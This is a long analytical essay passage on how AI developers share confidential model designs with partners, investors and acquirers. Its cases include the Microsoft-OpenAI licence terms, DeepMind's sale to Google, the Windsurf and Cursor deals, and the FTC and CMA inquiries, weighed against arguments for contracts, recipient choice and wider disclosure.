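Semafor's reporter did not think OpenAI was very nervous, because AI was advancing so fast that whatever Microsoft saw would soon be out of date, and OpenAI could hold back its newest research if relations worsened. The point about speed is fair for a single model, which may lose most of its value within a year, but a training method can stay useful for much longer. Semafor also found no confirmation that Microsoft was developing anything close to GPT-4 in scale, so its report gives no evidence that Microsoft had used the algorithms to build a rival.

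A few months later, OpenAI did withhold information about a model from Microsoft. In September 2024 it released a first version of o1, a reasoning model. On a video call that autumn with senior people from both companies, Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff to explain how o1 worked. According to The Information, he was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it had taught the model to reason before answering. The Information's account came from someone on the call and two other Microsoft employees who had heard about it, so it mostly gives Microsoft's view of the dispute.

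The two companies seem to have disagreed about what access to a launched product includes. Microsoft could run o1 and sell it without knowing how OpenAI had trained it. To build its own reasoning model, it would have wanted the training method. Competitors copied the idea without OpenAI's documentation, but having it might have saved Microsoft's engineers months of experiments.

The episode gives some support to the case for sharing under contract. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had a licence and its own engineers inside the company, but it still could not get a document that OpenAI had decided to withhold. A developer that shares its methods one at a time has some leverage as long as its partner wants the next one. But OpenAI used that leverage against a partner that believed it was entitled to the information. A developer that needed another $10 billion the following month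 might not have refused.

### October 2025: research IP and compute thresholds

The October 2025 agreement treated research separately from models and products. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft would keep its rights to research IP, which OpenAI defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, until the end of 2030 or until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first.

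In the announcement, OpenAI gave models for internal use as an example of research IP. It then wrote that "research IP does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code" or anything related to data centres, and that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". (Inference code runs a finished model, and fine-tuning code trains it further for particular tasks.) Microsoft therefore keeps its rights to all the listed items, though a quick reader could mistake them for things it may not have. The earlier end date for research IP does not apply to these rights.

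| Material | Category | When Microsoft's rights end |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential methods for developing models and systems | Research IP | When the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030, whichever is first |
| Models meant only for internal use or research | Research IP | The same |
| Architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code of other models | Non-research IP | After 2032, if they count as part of the models and products |
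| OpenAI's consumer hardware | Excluded | Microsoft has no rights to it |

Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, wrote that Microsoft would not have access to the weights or core architecture of any model considered "research". This seems to conflict with the announcement, which counts such models as research IP and gives Microsoft rights to research IP until the earlier date. Nolan was right that Microsoft kept access to the weights and core architecture of OpenAI's production models until 2032. The announcement's wording is confusing enough to explain the mistake, and Lockwood, who summarised the deal, also found the distinction between the two categories unclear.

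The agreement's categories do not match the usual distinction between a design and a finished system. A model's architecture is part of its design, and so is fine-tuning code, which shows how a developer trains the model after its main training. Microsoft keeps its rights to both for two years longer than its rights to the other methods, or longer still if the panel verifies AGI early. If the panel did so at the start of 2028, Microsoft would immediately lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential training methods, but it could use the architecture, weights and fine-tuning code of OpenAI's products until the end of 2032. With these it could run and modify OpenAI's models. To train a new model from the beginning, it would also need the confidential methods, which its engineers might already know.

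The expert panel settled an argument about who should decide that AGI had arrived. Under the older terms, OpenAI could decide alone, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early to escape its obligations. Now the panel would check OpenAI's declaration. This protects Microsoft from a premature declaration, but the panel can't prevent a late one because, under the announced terms, it has no role until OpenAI declares AGI.

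Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", apparently upper limits on computing power. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds, but said they were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

So the thresholds restricted nothing that anyone was building in October 2025, but they would begin to matter as training runs grew. For instance, if a threshold were ten times the size of the largest current system, and the largest systems tripled in size each year, Microsoft would reach it in a little over two years.

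### February and April 2026: from one licensee to possibly several

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that their own terms had not changed. Microsoft still had an exclusive licence to the IP in OpenAI's models and products, and the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it remained the same.

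Two months later they did change the terms. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under the October terms, those payments would have continued until the panel verified AGI.

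Willison took the words about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and notes that The Verge came to the same conclusion. This is clearly right for the payments but less certain for the designs, because OpenAI's announcement does not mention research IP, the expert panel or the compute thresholds. If the October terms still apply, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential methods until the panel verifies AGI or 2030 ends, and a declaration of AGI would still have consequences, though not for the payments.

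In that case, the April change may have made an honest declaration slightly more likely. Under the October terms, OpenAI could end its revenue-share payments by reaching AGI, which gave it a financial reason to declare early and gave Microsoft a reason to resist. A declaration no longer affects those payments, so the companies now have only the research rights to argue about.

The end of exclusivity, however, could make leaks more likely. Microsoft had wanted an exclusive licence to keep OpenAI's technology from its competitors, but exclusivity also limited the number of large companies that could hold OpenAI's architecture and weights. OpenAI can now license them to others, and each new licensee would add engineers and data centres through which they could leak.

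### Which clauses protect safety

A clause protects safety if it makes the recipient less likely to build or deploy something dangerous from what it has seen. By that standard, many of the terms are purely commercial. The revenue share, the purchase of cloud services and the exclusion of consumer hardware determine who earns what. The 2023 profit test is commercial too, although it governed a clause that OpenAI had presented as a protection for its mission. The right to embed staff served Microsoft's business and increased the number of people who could take a design outside OpenAI.

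The AGI cut-off kept the most powerful systems under the control of OpenAI's board, and it also gave OpenAI a way out of a licence that would have been very valuable to Microsoft. The cut-off became less useful for safety as the terms changed. In 2019 OpenAI's directors could have ended Microsoft's access to new models by their own judgement. By October 2025 Microsoft had rights to models from both before and after AGI, and only its rights to research IP would end with AGI.

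The remaining limit on research IP gives some protection, because a partner with no right to new methods after AGI will fall behind and could face a lawsuit if it kept using the old ones. But the clause takes effect very late. For anyone who fears that Microsoft might build a dangerous system from OpenAI's methods, the most worrying years are those just before AGI, when the methods are almost good enough and Microsoft has full rights to them.

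The compute thresholds come closest to directly limiting misuse risk, because they restrict what Microsoft builds and not just what it sees. They also protect OpenAI from competition by a company using OpenAI's methods, which is probably one reason OpenAI wanted them. But they are an incomplete safety measure, because the IP Microsoft receives includes better algorithms, which do more with the same amount of computing. If progress continued at the rate estimated for 2012 to 2023, a training run just under a fixed threshold two years from now would be equivalent to one using about eight times as much computing today. OpenAI could correct for this by lowering the threshold over time, but its announcement contains no such provision.

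The timing leaves another gap. The thresholds apply until OpenAI declares AGI, but the research rights continue until the panel has verified the declaration. Read literally, this lets Microsoft use all the research IP without any limit on computing power between the declaration and its verification, when a limit would matter most. The full contract may well close this gap.

Only the phrase about "appropriate safety guardrails" is explicitly about safety, and it covers models developed after AGI. OpenAI did not explain what the guardrails were, who would judge whether they were appropriate or what would happen if Microsoft ignored them. Enforcement matters because Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. OpenAI also did not announce any right to inspect Microsoft's training runs, or any requirement that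 Microsoft test a system built from OpenAI's methods before releasing it.

A contract could name the engineers who may read a design, set a size threshold below current frontier systems, and require the recipient to let outsiders examine what it trains. It could also cover companies the developer buys later, which became an issue when OpenAI tried to acquire the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025. But the developer would have to ask for these terms when it needed the money, and a partner as large as Microsoft could refuse. OpenAI got its best safety term in 2019, when it was small and Microsoft's executives doubted that AGI would ever arrive. In 2025 it needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise, and it gave up most of that term.

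## The case for choosing recipients by their goals

Another group thinks that the choice of recipient matters more than the contract. They would show an unpublished design only to people and organisations whose safety aims and incentives match the developer's, whatever terms others offered. A contract can forbid only the uses its drafters thought of, and nobody can list every dangerous use of a new method in advance. A recipient that wants the same outcome as the developer will avoid the dangerous uses the drafters missed, while one that wants something else will look for gaps. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI shows that even well-advised companies can leave large gaps in a contract.

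Courts also act late. If a recipient breaks its promise and releases a competing product, a court can make it pay damages, but damages won't undo a disaster. The developer may never find out that the recipient used its method.

Choosing recipients by their goals works only if the developer can judge those goals fairly accurately. Suppose one investor has a 50% chance of some day wanting to use a design carelessly, and a strict contract would stop it four times out of five. The chance of misuse is then 10%. A second investor has only a 5% chance of wanting to, and a loose contract would stop it one time in five, so the chance of misuse is 4%. The second investor is safer despite the weaker contract. But if the developer has misjudged the second investor, and its chance of wanting to is really 20%, the chance of misuse rises to 16%, which is higher than for the first investor.

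### What a developer can examine

The easiest place to start when judging a recipient's goals is its published safety policy. A policy is easy to write, but outsiders can hold the recipient to it. How the recipient acted when keeping a promise meant losing business is better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted use of its AI for the military. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal workers to stop using its assistant, Claude, as Desmarais reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026). A refusal that loses a company its government customers is stronger evidence than a written policy, but only about the promise it kept.

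A developer can also ask who could overrule the people making the promises, since the head of a research laboratory may be sincere and still answer to a parent company with other priorities. A company that is losing to a rival has a strong reason to skip safety work, even if its managers would rather not, whereas a foundation with no AI business gains nothing by rushing to use a design.

Other people may also gain access to a design through its recipient. Before showing a design to a small company, a developer needs to know who owns the company, who might buy it, and which licensees or investors have a right to see what it receives.

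### DeepMind's sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind, then a small British AI laboratory, in January 2014. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported at the time that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, Hassabis also made it a condition of the sale that DeepMind's technology would not end up in uses such as autonomous weapons, though this condition is less well documented than the ethics board.

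DeepMind's founders could choose their buyer only once, so the conditions also had to cover everything they invented afterwards.

The board did little that outsiders could see. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who sat on the board or what it discussed, or to confirm publicly that it had officially met. The newspaper's one on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", and that its discussions were confidential. According to the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, whom the 2026 commentary quotes, the board met once, informally, in 2015, and DeepMind and Google then effectively abandoned it.

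DeepMind later tried to negotiate a more autonomous structure. In 2021 Hassabis told staff that this effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy" and the full support of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

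Google's AI principles of 2018 ruled out weapons and surveillance. By Kirsch's account, Google dropped those exclusions in 2025 and signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2026. According to the commentary, the contract allows all lawful uses. More than 250 DeepMind employees had petitioned Google's chief scientist to fight for limits. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had organised the petition, resigned over the deal. He points out that Hassabis co-wrote the post removing the weapons ban, while Hassabis maintains that the principles have not changed.

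Kirsch also quotes Hassabis as saying he had decided to shift energy from "trustless negotiation" to "creating real trust". That is close to the view that the recipient matters more than the contract. The Pentagon deal counts against this view because it shows that a buyer can abandon its stated limits years after a sale, when the sellers can no longer take their work elsewhere. The deal does not show that Google built anything unsafe from DeepMind's research, and people disagree about whether military AI is wrong.

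Supporters of choosing recipients by their goals could reply that Google may still have been a better owner than the other companies able to pay, and that the founders should have kept some power to leave. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on governance and contract terms as well as the buyer's character.

### OpenAI's pledge to assist a careful project

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help another project, chosen almost entirely by that project's goals. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

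OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. If two careful developers are a few months apart, each may cut its safety work to beat the other. If one stops competing and helps the other, the other can spend those months on safety work. OpenAI did not say what help it would give, but sharing its unpublished designs would be an obvious way to help.

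OpenAI's later post *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause and the cap on investors' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI would presumably have judged for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. A company that had spent billions of dollars on its own attempt would find it easy to decide that the rival's values were wrong or that it wasn't close enough for the pledge to apply.

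In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the pledge. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but he did not explain this omission, which Desmarais pointed out. The new principles do not mention the Charter, so they do not formally withdraw the pledge, but another developer would be unwise to count on it.

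### Professed goals

The obvious objection to choosing recipients by their goals is that anyone who wants a valuable design can claim to care about safety. Sincere organisations also change their stated goals. Willison found that in 2024 OpenAI cut its mission statement to a single sentence that no longer mentions safety (*The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, 2026).

Even people who share a concern about safety may not trust one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that Hassabis planned to build AGI first and use the lead to make it safe. Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded OpenAI because they did not trust Hassabis with so much power, according to Kokotajlo's account in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. Hassabis's aims sounded much like theirs. A developer that honestly chooses recipients by shared goals can therefore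 still refuse someone whom another careful developer would accept.

Supporters can answer that a developer should give little weight to a recipient's stated goals and more to choices that required sacrifice and to long acquaintance. This makes fraud harder, but it favours people the developer already knows and gives well-intentioned newcomers few ways to prove their intentions.

### Anthropic's first investors

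Anthropic seems to have chosen some of its early investors partly for their views on AI risk. For its first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion, it invited several people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where concern about AI risk is common. One of them declined and later explained why.

This person did not want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. The person suspected that the company wanted the implicit endorsement of people known for worrying about safety. Anthropic might instead have wanted such people to hold it to account. But as the person remembered it, the money would have gone through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools small investments, whose manager would have held all the votes. Anthropic said that start-ups commonly do this.

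Investors without votes cannot push a developer into carelessness, which is a safeguard if some of them care only about returns, but they also cannot stop a developer that becomes careless on its own. If the developer chooses investors for their concern about safety and then gives them no vote, their goals affect little except how carefully they guard what they learn.

The same person's account is more encouraging about discretion. The person had formed a view of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, partly from his private document "The Big Blob of Compute". Discussing his views in public seemed bad etiquette, so the person waited until 2023, by which time the document had become a historical curiosity. The person cited etiquette rather than a contract, and kept quiet despite serious doubts about the company. This is only one person's recollection, and the document was an argument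 about AI, not a training recipe worth millions of dollars.

Others in the discussion that followed questioned the whole approach, because an investor whose goals match the public interest when it invests may have different incentives a year later. An investor in a leading AI developer loses money if regulation lowers the company's value, and may be shut out of later funding rounds if it criticises the company. A donor who expects no return has less of this problem.

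### Investors who also back rivals

An investor with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information can lose that access by taking an active stake in a competitor. Altman described this rule in court proceedings in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He said that investors in the 2024 funding round remained free to back rival AI companies, and called the rule an "industry standard" protection against the use of sensitive information to harm OpenAI.

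OpenAI had considered going further and asking new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors. In a private message that became public through Musk's lawsuit, Altman wrote that the company now had the leverage to do this, and that only a few companies ever could. A start-up that badly needs money cannot be so selective about its investors.

By 2026 even the largest developers shared investors. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Sequoia Capital, which first backed OpenAI in 2021, and Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, were both expected to join an Anthropic funding round of more than $20 billion. Both developers needed so much capital that they had to raise it from many of the same firms.

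Cutting off access makes sense in these circumstances, because an investor can own shares in two rivals without reading the research of either. But the rule does not consider how careful an investor is about safety. An investor that is indifferent to safety keeps its access if it has no stake in a rival, while a cautious investor can lose access by taking an active stake in another cautious developer.

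### Windsurf and Microsoft's rights

A recipient may already have promised someone else rights to its technology. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool. The deal collapsed in July, partly because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have extended to Windsurf's, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

Reports differ on who objected. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*, reported that Microsoft objected to some of the terms and that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to have Windsurf's technology. Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal* reports that Windsurf's own executives raised the problem. OpenAI then asked Microsoft for an exception like the one it had received when it bought io, a hardware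 start-up. Microsoft had agreed to that exception because it had no plans to make such devices, but it refused this time because Windsurf competed with its own coding tools. According to Nusca (2025), in *Google beats OpenAI to the Windsurf punch*, OpenAI confirmed only that its exclusive negotiating period had expired.

If Thurrott is right, Windsurf's executives followed this approach. They looked at the company behind the buyer and noticed that it was a direct competitor. A small developer that is about to show a design to a larger one should check for the same conflict before the first technical meeting.

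Google then licensed Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and much of its research team. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* put the cost at about $2.4 billion, including several years of pay for the people who moved. The licence was not exclusive, so Windsurf could still sell the same technology, and another start-up, Cognition, soon bought the rest of the company, including its intellectual property. Microsoft did not get the technology but two other companies did, so choosing recipients carefully does not necessarily reduce their number.

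### Cursor's new owner

Another objection is that a well-chosen recipient can come under someone else's control through a sale or inheritance. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls that OpenAI's co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died, and that Musk said perhaps he should pass it to his children.

Supporters of choosing by goals can reply that a change-of-control clause lets the developer choose again. OpenAI had such a clause in its contract with Cursor, a coding tool that offered customers OpenAI's models. The contract let Cursor use the models but did not give it their designs. Shah and Kalia (2026) reported that SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy the start-up behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August.

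On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed to cut off access on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI justified this mainly by the new owner's record. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI would also keep future models from Cursor. It said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra, its next model.

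OpenAI later reversed its decision, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The company let the November date pass, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. SpaceX's customers would get OpenAI's newest models, including Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement contains stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and OpenAI said it had also improved its own safeguards.

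Grok Build still belonged to SpaceX in December. In August OpenAI had argued that it could not rely on SpaceX to keep a contract, but three months later it relied on a stricter one. OpenAI could take that risk because it still ran the models itself and could cut SpaceX off again if the new terms failed. It could not have taken back a design once it had shared it, so a developer that shares designs has to consider beforehand who might buy the recipient.

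### Safety language and commercial rivalry

Critics can also say that developers talk about shared goals when they want to hurt a competitor. They can draw heavily on the Cursor case. SpaceX bought the company to obtain a coding tool that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and similar products, according to Fortune (2026). The research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the cutoff made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex.

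The reversal may also have had commercial reasons. OpenAI did not explain it, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relayed some of TechCrunch's speculation. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have hoped that OpenAI would become a big customer of its data centres, like Anthropic, which reportedly pays it $1.25 billion a month. The details of the new protections are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those protections dealt with the problem OpenAI had described.

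Anthropic had made a similar choice the year before, in June 2025, when it blocked Windsurf's access to Claude after news that OpenAI would buy the start-up. The decision suited Anthropic's business because it kept its models out of a competitor's product, though the company may also have had other reasons.

One way to tell concern for safety from competitive motives is to ask whether the developer stood to lose by its choice. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board that could have restricted their own work and their buyer's, and the reported military condition would have closed off a source of revenue. OpenAI's pledge would have required it to give up the race to a competitor. DeepMind's conditions and OpenAI's pledge both suggest a real concern for safety, although neither had much effect. OpenAI's rule on investors and the dispute over Windsurf suggest a competitive motive, because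 the people involved cited rival products and the value of confidential information.

The evidence on Cursor is mixed. OpenAI gave up some sales by announcing the cutoff, and the breaches it listed were a fair reason for distrust, but the quick return to business with the same owner suggests that commercial interests mattered a great deal. Anthropic's first investors are also hard to classify. The company sought out people who worried about AI risk, but their approval would help its reputation, and it apparently gave them no power to act on their worries.

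A developer that keeps its training method from a reckless competitor protects the public, even if it only wanted to protect its sales. But commercial and safety concerns can lead a developer to choose different recipients. A careful rival may be the safest organisation to show a design to but the one the developer is least willing to help, while a careless customer with no competing product may get access easily.

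## The case for wider disclosure instead of private access

A fourth group thinks private access is the worst option. If a design is too dangerous to publish, they argue, a developer shouldn't give it to a large technology company, which is better able to build from it than almost anyone else. If the design is safe enough for that company, other people have a claim to see it too. A private deal gives the design to whoever has the most money and hardware. Safety researchers who might have found a flaw in it don't get to see it, and neither do smaller rivals or the public.

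This argument is weak against a foundation with no data centres, which gains no advantage over anyone by reading a grant application. It is much stronger against cloud computing companies that finance frontier developers and also build their own models. Competition regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have examined these companies' deals with developers.

### What the cloud companies received

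In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships and hand over internal documents. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what staff found. By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

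More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods and source code, in some cases with a right to test or sell it. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, so these insights are the kind of design developers usually keep secret.

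Companies shared much of this knowledge through staff exchanges. Under at least one partnership, employees could spend most of their time working with the other company, and one company described them as "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. At least one cloud company could also see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

Cloud companies worked with their AI developer partners on the cloud companies' own AI chips, and so learned early what a leading developer would need. At least one cloud company received its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand for AI infrastructure.

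Some of the cloud companies hoped to learn how to build better models themselves. One called its partnership a bridge until its own model was competitive. One wrote that a partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining such models faster than waiting for its own to mature. Another internal document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

The developers got a lot in return, including engineering help and computing discounts sometimes much larger than the cloud companies advertised. The FTC did not show that any cloud company had built a competing model from what it learned. To protect trade secrets, FTC staff usually wrote "at least one" partner instead of naming it, so readers often cannot tell which company received what. In a post about the study, the FTC left open how the cloud companies pass information between their investment, cloud and AI development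 teams. A company that keeps those teams apart gains much less from a partner's design than one that lets them talk freely.

Two of the FTC's commissioners objected to part of the study. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish it because it explained how the partnerships worked, but dissented from the section on their possible effects. He wrote that a quick study of three deals between five companies could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and that readers should skip that section or treat it "with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, took the same position.

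The two commissioners' objection weakens the claim that the cloud companies' access to designs and other secrets has harmed competition. It doesn't affect the evidence that the companies received this information, which both commissioners thought worth publishing. Critics of private access can reasonably rely on the study to show that the access occurred, but they need other evidence that it harmed competition.

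### What the UK inquiries revealed

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the same three partnerships to decide whether any was a merger. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon had a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services and a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Amazon had a right to hear first about any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA closed this inquiry without deciding whether Amazon had gained influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales were under £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any UK market appeared to be below 25%.

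Google had similar consultation rights under a side letter. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found a good deal of contact between the two companies, mostly technical and about supplying computing and distributing Anthropic's models. It concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, partly because other investors had similar rights and Anthropic had other sources of computing and money.

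Google and Anthropic signed the first version of that letter in October 2022, but the CMA learned of the rights in it only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. If a regulator can take 18 months to learn what an investor is entitled to, safety researchers and small rivals have little chance of finding out on their own.

Microsoft, whose licence was then still exclusive, had the strongest rights of the three. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), OpenAI also had to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the CMA redacted what they were from the published decision. The CMA thought Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Because Microsoft had already had material influence since 2019, the CMA found that nothing had changed enough to count as a new merger. It warned that this did not mean the partnership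 raised no competition concerns.

So none of the three decisions settles whether private access is harmful, but they show how little the public can learn about it. For example, someone worried about what Microsoft might build from OpenAI's research can't find out from the CMA's full decision which research OpenAI had to hand over.

### The donor's complaint in Musk v. Altman

Donors have their own reason to object to private access. Musk claimed that he donated to a charity that would do open research for everyone's benefit, and that the work was later licensed exclusively to one of the world's richest companies. Donors who paid for the early research received no comparable rights.

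In 2018, a year before Microsoft became OpenAI's licensee, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, anticipated this complaint in an email that became public through the lawsuit. He wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its plans to make money, and could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could use the talent it attracted to build a closed, for-profit one.

Musk was a poor representative of donors who wanted open research. Emails show that he agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science, and that in 2017 he wanted to control a for-profit version of it himself. But the complaint could still be sound, since someone who gave $1,000 because the founders praised open-source AI never saw those emails.

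In May 2026 the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether the complaint had merit. He had publicly objected to Microsoft's exclusive GPT-3 licence in 2020 but did not sue until 2024. A donor who cares about openness would be wise to get a written promise to publish and to challenge any breach quickly. However, such a promise could force a developer to publish a method it now considers dangerous.

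### Bostrom on short-term and long-term openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined whether AI developers should be open. He considered source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because a developer can be open about some and secret about others.

Bostrom thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term. Once an idea is published, everyone who could benefit from it can use it. Companies might then invest too little in invention, as Arrow feared, but Bostrom saw other reasons for them to do open research. Publication attracts good scientists, who want credit for their work, and a company that does its own research can more easily understand and use other people's.

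He was much less sure about the long term. Openness about code and science helps rivals catch up with the leading developer, which then has less time to spend on safety if it wants to finish first. But openness also makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI and take most of its benefits. It may also bring those benefits sooner, which matters a lot to people alive today but much less to someone who gives equal weight to all future generations.

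Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and long term. Shared safety techniques make it easier for every developer to be careful, and a developer that is open about its goals lets others judge whether to cooperate with it or try to stop it.

His analysis supports part of the case against private access. A developer that gives its methods to one large partner helps a potential competitor catch up, so private access has some of the long-term drawbacks of openness. But society gets few of the short-term benefits, since nobody else can use or check the work. The long-term drawbacks are smaller than under full publication, however, because the developer has helped only one competitor.

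### Every well-funded actor at once

The main argument against publishing designs instead of sharing them privately is that publication gives more organisations the chance to misuse them. Suppose ten organisations have the money, machines and engineers to use a new training method, and each has an independent 5% chance of using it recklessly. Showing the method to one of them carries a 5% chance of reckless use, while publishing it raises the chance that at least one of the ten is reckless to about 40%. After publication, the developer also can't set conditions, and the ten may include organisations that no careful developer would have dealt with.

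Publication may also help small rivals less than its supporters hope, because many of these rivals lack the computing power to use a new training method. In a 2023 internal document quoted by the FTC, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing for AI. The cloud companies had access to their own machines, so they could have used a published design straight away. Publication would end their privileged access to the design but leave them much of their advantage.

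People who favour disclosure have a good answer for harmless designs, because the ten organisations don't matter if nobody could do much damage with the method. For dangerous designs, the reply seems to me to rule out full publication, but it doesn't justify private access, because it might equally persuade a developer to show the design to nobody.

A developer could also widen access without publishing. If it lets a partner's engineers study a design, it could let a few independent safety researchers, who have no financial stake in the design, look for flaws on the same confidential terms. These researchers have no data centres, so they could not easily build from it. They would add some risk of a leak, but perhaps not much. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, as in Conjecture's example, adding three safety researchers to a partner's 20 engineers would lower the chance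 that everyone keeps it from about 36% to about 31%.

This answers the complaint that safety researchers lack access, though rivals and the public would still have to trust what those researchers told them.

### Sharing ownership instead of designs

Bostrom (2025) has since proposed a way to spread the benefits of AGI without publishing anything. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he suggests that one or more companies should develop AGI and let people and governments around the world buy shares. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could own large stakes, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

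He hopes that powerful people who own shares will want to protect the company's property rights, and that rival countries will be less hostile to a project they partly own. He also thinks the plan is realistic because the present system already resembles it.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an AGI project owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the money further.

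Even so, 0.90 is extremely unequal. People with no savings could take part only if a government, pension fund or charity bought shares for them. Some versions of the plan also give founders shares with 1,000 votes each, so control could be much more concentrated than profit.

For someone who objects to private access, the proposal solves only part of the problem. Shareholders would receive profits and votes but would not see the designs. Raising money from millions of people should help, because the company would depend less on any one partner that insists on seeing its research. But the company could still give a partner private access after listing its shares. US rules stop a listed company from giving important information only to favoured investors, with an exception for those who agree to keep it confidential.

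### Safety findings that developers keep private

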